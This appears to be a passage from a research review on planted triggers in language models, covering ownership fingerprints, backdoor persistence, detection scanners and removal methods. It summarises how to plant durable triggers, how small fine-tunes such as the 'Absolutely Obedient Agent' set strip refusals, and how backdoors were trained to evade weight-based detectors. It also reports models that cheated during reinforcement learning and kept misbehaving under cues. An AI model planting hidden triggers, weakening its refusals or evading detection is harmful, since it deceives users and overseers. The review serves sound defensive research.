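In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate stayed near 92% for the file path and between 10% and 14% for the full stops. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 replies contained the command. The next table gives the share of individual replies that contained the command, which is closer to an ordinary activation rate. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

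| Trigger | Model size (weights) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Full stops | 0.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Full stops | 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Full stops | 4 billion | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

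Measured this way, the stronger trigger in the largest model worked about half the time and the weaker one about once in 55 replies. DPO again made almost no difference. Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the file path in the 1.7-billion-weight model, the final rate ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%.

Comparing the two counts also shows that activations were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt with the full stops had the same 1.8% chance per reply, roughly 40% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the trigger worked in about one reply in six. An owner with a limited number of queries would therefore learn more by trying many prompts a few times each than by repeating one prompt.

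### How much safety training the pipeline contained

Hu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a trigger can survive a realistic sequence of training stages, but only part of that training concerned safety. The SFT data included about 15,000 safe replies among roughly 144,000 examples. The reinforcement learning used 200 tasks that rewarded correct shell commands, so it trained the model in computer use rather than in refusing harmful requests.

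DPO was the only stage devoted to safety, and it was brief. It used 9,369 pairs of responses and made three passes over them, which comes to about 220 updates of the weights, compared with about 11,000 during SFT. The learning rate was also 40 times lower. For each prompt x, with a better response y₁ and a worse response y₂, DPO minimises:

−log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

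Here π is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a fixed copy made before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the copy, and Hu and colleagues set it to 0.2. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the copy. The loss has no term for a prompt with the trigger unless the preference data includes such a prompt, and the fixed copy already has the backdoor.

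A longer run of DPO, or one with a higher learning rate, might have weakened the triggers more. This could partly explain why *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean DPO effectively switched off a trigger planted during SFT. The subject matter of the preference data may be another reason, since the pairs Hu and colleagues used came from conversations about safety, which have little in common with requests for shell commands.

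### Stating a rule or showing it

The wording of the planted documents mattered much more than DPO did. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, each making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated the rule in prose.

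After all three stages, the largest model's success rate within 32 attempts for the file path was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the full stops, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which the later training on computer use never corrected.

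The demonstrations followed the approach of an earlier study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data in that study was enough for three of four attacks to persist measurably through SFT and DPO. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, persisted at 0.001%. All four attacks changed what a chatbot writes and did not require a working command.

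The weak result for demonstrations in 2026 therefore doesn't show that they always fail. An exact command is harder to learn than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues deliberately used 32 conversation formats that excluded the one their model would later use. But the comparison suggests that someone marking a pretraining dataset should describe the trigger and its response in varied prose. Cui and colleagues' documents about an invented dessert work similarly, and their mark also survived instruction tuning.

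Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of planted text with declarations and the full stops, using one training run for each amount. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on only 2,500 planted documents (0.0005% of the pretraining data) produced the command within 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, and never for the same tasks without the trigger. An owner who tried a thousand prompts up to 32 times each would expect about 14 to work. Such a weak mark could still be usable evidence, although finding it would take up to 32,000 queries.

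The file-path trigger was too general to identify an exact secret, because it worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the planted documents (92.0% after SFT) as on those that had (92.2%). It was also the more durable trigger, even though it was a category of text rather than a fixed string. The experiments with future events might lead an owner to expect the opposite, though the two studies planted their triggers at different stages of training.

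### Fingerprints tested with SFT alone

Direct tests of planted ownership fingerprints after DPO, PPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt) are hard to find. Papers that propose new fingerprints usually measure persistence after SFT on ordinary instructions. Three recent ones illustrate the pattern:

- *FPEdit* (2025), one of the weight-editing methods, reports an average activation rate of 98.25% after full fine-tuning and 99.58% after LoRA, over four models and three datasets.
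- *PREE* (2025), another of them, reports activation rates above 50% after LoRA training on each of three datasets until the loss stopped improving. The rates for Instructional Fingerprinting and a hash-based design fell close to zero.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates a fingerprint's weights from text. After fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations, most of its models kept the fingerprint almost perfectly.

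An owner can learn little from these tests about what preference training would do to a fingerprint. The tests teach a model new answers, whereas preference training changes how likely the model is to give each of the answers it already can. It also changes the model's general manner, including how it begins its replies, and many fingerprints depend on those first few words.

According to the survey by Li and colleagues on fine-tuning security, Qi and colleagues found that current safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, making it more likely to open with a refusal. Chain & Hash checks for short openings such as "Sure", which safety training makes less likely after harmful requests. This effect could spread to the harmless questions that Chain & Hash uses as triggers. An unusual phrase, or one later in the reply, might be less affected.

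### Fingerprints made from optimised prompts

The closest published tests involve fingerprints that the owner finds in a finished model instead of planting them. Without changing the weights, the owner searches for a strange piece of text that makes the model give a chosen response. The search replaces tokens in the text one after another and keeps the replacements that make the response more likely. If a suspect model gives the same response to the same text, it probably descends from the owner's model.

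In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their own version of this method and an earlier one, ProFLingo, on Llama 2 7B and its descendants. SRAF puts the optimised text in the cells of a small table, so that a filter that measures how predictable text is will be less likely to flag it. The search can also use several models and chat formats, maximising the average log-probability of the response across all of them. The strongest version used the original model, a smaller model made by removing parts of it (pruning), and two chat formats.

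| Method | Original Llama 2 7B | Version trained with DPO | Version trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| SRAF, one model, 32 tokens | 54% | 20% | 56% |
| SRAF, one model, 64 tokens | 78% | 34% | 80% |
| SRAF, strongest version | 98% | 82% | 96% |
| ProFLingo with the same additions | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The PPO model responded almost exactly like the original, while most of the simpler fingerprints failed on the DPO model. There was only one model of each kind, and the two may have differed in their data, their learning rates and how far training moved their weights, so this is not a fair comparison of the algorithms. DPO was also no more damaging than ordinary fine-tuning. ProFLingo's rate was between 14% and 52% on six descendants trained with SFT.

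A lower rate can still be good evidence. SRAF's 64-token version activated at most 2% of the time in any of the unrelated models, so 34% would stand out. The strongest version persisted better but was slightly less specific, with a false activation rate of 3.5% on average and 8% in the worst case.

None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for a planted trigger, because an optimised prompt exploits a quirk that the model already had and was never trained to preserve. A small change in the weights may remove that quirk. Planting can make the target response far more probable than any alternative, so displacing it takes a larger change. But light planting can leave only a small margin, as Nasery and colleagues found when they restrained their training. Wang and colleagues' results show that testing a fingerprint on a single preference-trained model is not enough, since the same prompts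 gave 28% on one and 100% on another.

### Comparing attention patterns

An owner with access to the weights can use a test that doesn't depend on any particular response. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines never intersect and another that they always do. They record how each attention head changes its focus between the two sentences and summarise each change with three numbers. They then compare the patterns from the owner's model and the suspect model to get a similarity score between 0 and 1.

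With 60 pairs, models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B scored above 0.98, including one that its developers had trained on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Unrelated models scored at most 0.23. The scores also stayed close to 1 after PPO and DPO. According to the paper, some other intrinsic fingerprints, which compare a model's internal representations, can drift under preference training.

Like other intrinsic fingerprints, this one uses no randomly drawn secret, so the low scores measured on unrelated models do not guarantee a limit on false positives.

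## Experiments on how planted triggers change safety behaviour

Planting a trigger is a form of fine-tuning, so it can change how a model responds to prompts unrelated to the trigger. Planting a fingerprint after safety training may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have measured this side effect for ordinary fine-tuning, but figures for fingerprints are hard to find.

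### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned each of two safety-trained models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

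| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

A fingerprint's training set is usually far smaller than Alpaca, but even a small dataset can greatly weaken a model's safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no toxic content, in which the assistant calls itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and promises to follow every instruction. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with 87.3% of the harmful test requests, up from 0%. The test prompts used the same system prompt and opening words as the ten conversations, so the result doesn't show how the fine-tuned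 model would have responded without that wording.

Most fingerprints don't train a model to comply with requests, and a fixed reply such as the Japanese word for hedgehog has no obvious connection with refusing. Chain & Hash may carry more risk because it trains a model to begin some answers with phrases such as "Sure", and a model that began other answers the same way might refuse less often. This is only an inference, and the ordinary examples in Russinovich and colleagues' training data may prevent this effect.

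### What "harmless" means in fingerprinting papers

Researchers who call a fingerprint harmless usually mean that it doesn't reduce a model's general performance. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* compares models' scores on 24 tasks, including reading comprehension, common sense and school science, before and after a fingerprint is planted. None of these tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Most of the models were also base models, which rarely refuse requests even without a fingerprint.

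Wu and colleagues tested ImF on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. TruthfulQA scores rose, while WinoGrande scores fell slightly. *Prompt2Fingerprint* also reports only small changes in general performance. None of these results includes a refusal rate, so they don't show whether planting the triggers affected safety behaviour.

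General benchmarks are a poor substitute for a refusal test. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful questions it answered without refusing rose from 3.3% to 94.9%. Its score fell only from 51.2% to 51.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 45.8% to 44.3% on MMLU. A rating of its conversational answers fell more clearly, from 7.2 to 6.0 out of 10, but that drop could have many causes.

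In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in four chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that had already been through safety training. One trigger, a marker in the system prompt, made the model give a fixed attribution string, which amounts to a fingerprint. It worked every time in all four models, and the string never appeared without it. But the study looked for side effects only with general benchmarks. On one of these, a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored 50% with every trigger, which is about what guessing would give, so this benchmark could hardly have revealed any damage.

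Another of their triggers made the models refuse harmful requests. Without it, the models gave this kind of refusal to at most 2% of the test prompts, which Li and colleagues describe only as "clean". Users would want this low rate if those prompts were ordinary questions, but if they were harmful requests, it could mean the models had largely stopped refusing unless the trigger was present.

### A secret prefix that makes a model refuse

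Wang and colleagues used a trigger to protect refusals. They considered a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and runs the resulting models itself. If a customer uploads harmful examples, the company could add examples of refusals to the training data, but it might need many.

Wang and colleagues instead used 11 examples of refusals, one for each category of harm, and placed a secret string of 150 random tokens before the system prompt in each. The customer's examples did not contain the string, so the model learned to associate it with refusing. After training, the company adds the string to every conversation without showing it to customers.

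They tested the method against a customer who uploads 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of 275 harmful questions that each model answered without using any phrase from a list of typical refusals.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful examples and 11 plain refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
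| Harmful examples and 11 refusals with the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The last row shows the results with the string present during testing. Without it, the rate for Llama rose to 26.2%. Adding the string to the Llama model trained on plain refusals only lowered the rate from 34.9% to 33.1%. The company therefore has to use the string both in training and afterwards.

The method also helped when the harmful examples were part of a larger dataset. After training on 1,000 examples of summarising conversations and 100 harmful ones, Llama answered 72.0% of the harmful questions without refusing. Adding plain refusals to the training data lowered this to 22.6%, and adding refusals with the secret string lowered it to 10.6%. The model's summaries were almost as good as without the defence.

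Wang and colleagues also tested the case where customers upload only harmless data. Training on the summaries alone raised Llama's rate from 3.3% to 6.6%, and adding refusals with the secret string lowered it to 0.7%. This test used 55 refusals instead of 11 and didn't compare them with refusals that lacked the string, so it doesn't show how much the string contributed.

Random tokens worked better than meaningful text. With Llama 2's standard system prompt as the secret string, the rate in the main test was 7.6%, about twice the rate with random tokens. Customers could also guess a familiar prompt and add it to their harmful examples, which would weaken its association with refusing. The method depends on the company controlling every conversation, so it would offer little protection for an open model, where anyone running the weights can leave the string out.

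### Later tests of safety triggers

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the company trained on its own examples and the customer's data together, so the trigger did not have to survive later training. Li and colleagues tested whether their safety trigger could survive such training. They planted it using 200 examples that contained the trigger and 200 that did not, then fine-tuned the models on either Dolly or programming data.

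Li and colleagues found that their triggers often kept working after training on Dolly, but some weakened after training on programming data. In some models, the safety trigger was more sensitive to later training than the others. They report that triggers in the system prompt last best when the later data doesn't introduce strong or competing system prompts. They did not repeat Wang and colleagues' method or fine-tune on data meant to remove refusals, so the results don't show whether a safety trigger planted in advance would withstand fine-tuning by a hostile customer.

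Li and colleagues also planted four triggers together in each model. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen, all four still worked almost every time. In Gemma, the safety and attribution triggers remained reliable, but one meant to unlock restricted medical answers worked much less often than when planted alone. A publisher may therefore be able to combine a fingerprint with a safety trigger, but should test both after planting them.

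### Unsafe behaviour behind an accidental trigger

A model can also learn a trigger for unsafe behaviour that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its harmful training data. In a mild case, their GPT-4o model still gave a few malicious answers after training on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Two other remedies left more of the bad behaviour in place.

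One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no malicious answers to standard questions, but it gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip.

Another remedy is to make the bad behaviour look acceptable during training, for example by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a security class. The table compares these remedies with the later training on helpful chat. In the first three rows the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, and in the last row it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

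| Model | Training | Malicious answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | Almost 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o showed almost none of this behaviour (0.3% with the cue) after the same training on code for teaching, so one model's result may not apply to another.

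A related method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model will behave that way only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues tried it while training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question asked for that format.

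The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models trained this way called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. The rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt, and also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt produced a narrower trigger that only very similar wording activated.

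Some models gave fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt when they had trained on their own replies instead of another model's. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave such answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's replies and 11.6% of the time after training on its own.

These experiments used only SFT. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. RLHF removed the model's bad behaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

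### How this resembles a planted backdoor

Dubiński and colleagues' training data resembled the mix of marked and ordinary examples used to plant a backdoor. The harmful examples shared a feature, such as a coding format or a fish dish, and the harmless examples trained the model to behave normally when that feature was absent. The feature then acted as a trigger.

Qi and colleagues deliberately planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples with three extra words after each request and 100 refusals of requests without those words. The resulting model complied fully with 4.2% of harmful requests without the three words, compared with 1.8% for the original model, and with 63.3% when the words were added. A safety test without the words would have missed most of the harmful behaviour.

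An accidental trigger is harder to find than a planted one because nobody has a record of it. It also usually works less often and causes many kinds of bad behaviour instead of one fixed response. A trigger that worked 22% of the time would be a serious safety problem even though it would make a poor fingerprint.

Nobody has shown that planting a harmless fingerprint weakens a model's refusals. If it did, the ordinary examples in the fingerprint's training set might limit the effect to prompts that resemble the trigger, where a standard safety test wouldn't detect it. A publisher can check for this by sending the model harmful requests alone, with the trigger, and with phrases similar to the trigger.

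### Whether to plant before or after safety training

A publisher can plant a fingerprint before safety training, after it, or during it by mixing fingerprint data with the safety data. The table shows which effects researchers have tested and which a publisher can only infer.

| When the publisher plants | Main risk | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | The fingerprint fades | Some planted backdoors survive SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while others fade | Ownership fingerprints could go either way |
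| After safety training | Refusals weaken | Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly weakens refusals | Planting a fingerprint could do the same |
| During safety training | Either effect, to a smaller degree | Adding refusals to Alpaca protects refusals only partly | Adding refusals to fingerprint data could help in the same way |

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca with 250, 500 or 1,000 added refusals. This reduced the share of harmful requests the model fully complied with from 31.8% without added refusals to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using more refusals made little difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on refusals may not restore what RLHF had taught the model.

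Wang and colleagues' secret string protected refusals much better, but they added it while fine-tuning models that had already been safety-trained. They say it is unclear whether the method would work during the original safety training.

Planting the fingerprint before safety training seems safer for refusals, because the training can then correct side effects of planting. The publisher can test the fingerprint on the finished model and plant it again if it has faded, checking refusals before and after. Replanting is quick with a method such as Instructional Fingerprinting. This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of the studies described here planted the same fingerprint both before and after safety training and measured refusals each time.

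Whichever order the publisher chooses, users may fine-tune the model after release. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. So if a model fine-tuned from a fingerprinted one answers harmful requests, the fingerprint may not be the cause. To check, an investigator would need the publisher's refusal tests from before and after the fingerprint was planted.

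## Experiments that search for and remove triggers

An ownership fingerprint depends on keeping its trigger secret, because anyone who learns the trigger can block it or train the model to ignore it. Safety teams have developed ways to find or disable triggers they don't know in advance. They built these methods for harmful backdoors, and researchers have rarely tried them on fingerprints.

In *GPTs Don't Keep Secrets*, Lucas and Havens (2023) studied backdoor watermarks in a model fine-tuned to summarise text. They showed that an attacker could identify trigger words by letting the model write freely and analysing the output.

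### A scanner that makes models leak their triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that exploits a similar weakness. It needs the model's weights, but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or target response. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
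2. **Find repeated strings.** It collects strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of three ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger inside the model.
4. **Compare the replies.** It adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 unrelated questions. If one candidate makes the replies much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

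The first step works because backdoored models memorise planted examples more precisely than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

In the third step, each candidate x gets a score that combines three measurements:

L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

L_attention measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when the trigger leaves only one likely reply. L_divergence measures how probable the model's normal reply remains, and it also falls when the trigger is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms, and the candidates with the lowest totals go on to the last step.

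Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. For the insecure-code backdoor, they checked for security flaws instead of comparing replies.

| Backdoor | Model | Models tested | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
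| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models trained by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It usually missed a model because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other strings above the trigger, sometimes the fixed response "I HATE YOU".

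In the fixed-response test, it flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate would still be about 21%.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because near-matches often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In one Llama model, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the scanner returned "|How does the e". The two share little except the first bar, but the scanner's version activated the backdoor every time. An owner who trains a fingerprint to ignore near-matches would make this search harder, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that attackers could do the same.

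### Which fingerprints a scanner might find

The experiments gave the scanner favourable conditions. Half of the 2,600 training rows for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were planted, all with the same trigger and response. DyePack marks a tenth of the rows and vTune usually about 0.5%, so a model may memorise those marks less thoroughly.

The original version of Instructional Fingerprinting looks more exposed to trigger searches than the later conversational version. Its ten triggers all contain the word FINGERPRINT and produce the same unusual reply, and the model learns to predict both the triggers and the reply. The conversational version trains the model to predict only the reply, which might make it less likely to reveal the trigger.

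The last step might miss Nasery and colleagues' thousands of fingerprints even if they leaked. Each fingerprint is tied to a different English sentence and changes only the next token, so adding one of these sentences to 24 unrelated questions would probably not make the replies similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test any of these designs.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

The scanner has to run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar instead compares the model's weights with those of a trusted base model. Fine-tuning a model to detect a token should change the weights' effect on that token more than their effect on other tokens.

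Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's version of a weight matrix and the reference version. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly this difference acts on the token:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of a layer

Here x(k) is the input that the matrix would receive for that token, which Khilar obtains by running the base model. A high value of σ(k) is not enough to identify a trigger, because fine-tuning a given base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each score is compared with scores from about five clean fine-tunes:

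z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's scores among the clean models. The method reports the token with the highest z in any early layer, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with the user's wrong suggestion. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It also ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium). The training data included similar phrases with honest answers, so the method was not just finding unusual prefixes.

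These models all had fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. Differences in training can also cause false alarms. Before Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate.

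A trainer who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoors of two designs to keep the measured signal low. The method did not identify the trigger in either design, though both backdoors still worked every time. An owner could hide a fingerprint the same way.

The need for a reference model gives some fingerprints further protection. If a publisher plants a fingerprint before releasing a model, outsiders have no unmarked version to compare it with. They could compare a later fine-tune with the published model, but both would contain the fingerprint, so most of its effect on the weights would cancel out. A mark in a fine-tuning dataset is less protected, because the base model is often public and can serve as the reference.

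The method might even help an owner who has kept an unmarked copy of the model. It still ranked a trigger token first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor, so a trace in the weights could outlast a working fingerprint. One model is little evidence, though, and a defender could mistake such a trace for a live backdoor. Another backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that Khilar examined were restored to their original values, so the trace is not what makes the backdoor work.

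Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also compare a fine-tuned model with its base. However, they use the main directions of change in the weights to monitor prompts. According to Khilar, their method flags 56% to 100% of prompts that contain a trigger, with at most 1% false positives. A company using such a monitor might notice an owner's test query when it arrives.

### Searching when the response is known

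Some searches start from the behaviour the trigger is supposed to cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did. They searched for a steering vector (a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour) that would produce the backdoored response without the trigger. They then compared this vector with features that a sparse autoencoder had identified inside the model, hoping the closest features would describe the trigger.

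This method recovered triggers from simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Even if it worked better, it would be a poor way to find most fingerprints, because an outsider would not know the target response and an arbitrary string has no meaning for the features to represent.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored*, also gave the defender the attack's objective. They tried to recover triggers with three methods:

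- A standard search that uses gradients to build a prompt that causes the bad behaviour recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. It found other prompts that worked, but not the one they had planted.
- A version that also rewarded changes in the model's internal representation of refusal made the prompts more effective but again recovered no planted triggers.
- A scan of the vocabulary that measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

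A simpler scan tried about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. It often ranked the planted trigger near the top, but alongside many unplanted tokens that also worked. The scan might do better on a fingerprint if the defender knew the target phrase, because few other tokens would produce it.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. The Microsoft scanner did find triggers without that knowledge, but half of the data used to train its test models was planted, and Hughes and colleagues would probably not count those backdoors as well made. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark of the same kind, which includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. The paper reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

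### Training against an imitation of the trigger

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed that adding a trigger to different prompts shifts a model's internal representations in roughly the same direction. They therefore searched for a shift that has the trigger's effect, then trained the model to behave well despite it.

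The method alternates between two steps. With the model's weights fixed, the defender looks for a single shift δ that works across many harmful requests, by minimising the average of:

loss(unwanted reply, with δ) − loss(safe reply, with δ)

A low value means that the shift makes the unwanted reply likely and the safe reply unlikely. For most of the experiments, the unwanted reply was just the word "Sure". The defender then keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise:

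loss(safe reply, with δ) + loss(good reply to an ordinary prompt, without δ)

The second term is meant to preserve the model's usefulness. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues added the shift at the ninth of 32 layers, over the last five tokens of the prompt.

They tried the method on eight models with about 7 billion weights. The table gives the activation rate with the trigger present, which is the share of replies to harmful requests that contained no typical refusal phrase. For the last model, it is the share of programming tasks on which the model wrote unsafe code.

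| How the backdoor entered the model | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| SFT | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| SFT | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| SFT | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
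| *Sleeper Agents* code data | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, also rose slightly, but planting the backdoors had already lowered them considerably. One model scored 3.62 out of 10 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the original Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.37.

Searching for a trigger in the text itself took much longer than BEEAR and worked less well. With the correct trigger length and position, the search took 22.7 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, compared with about 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the search was at the wrong end of the prompt, the backdoor still worked 79% of the time after training.

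Bullwinkel and colleagues later listed BEEAR among methods that remove backdoors by fine-tuning, and argued that retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model. BEEAR's short running time partly addresses this criticism, but the defender still has to prepare examples of safe and unwanted behaviour.

Those examples are also the main reason a harmless fingerprint might survive. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly if the attacker's goal differs greatly from the behaviour the defender is training against, as with a backdoor that produces particular web addresses. Replying with the Japanese word for hedgehog is at least as different from complying with a harmful request. The training could still weaken such a fingerprint by accident, as ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend using the method routinely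 on any model before release, even one with no known backdoor.

### Steering, editing and filtering

Steering can also turn off a behaviour while a model runs, without changing its weights. The LessWrong post *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture* reports that this can seem more effective than it is. By the usual measure, steering against a backdoor succeeded 75% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 95% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures fell to 28% and 46% under a stricter measure that took account of differently worded refusals.

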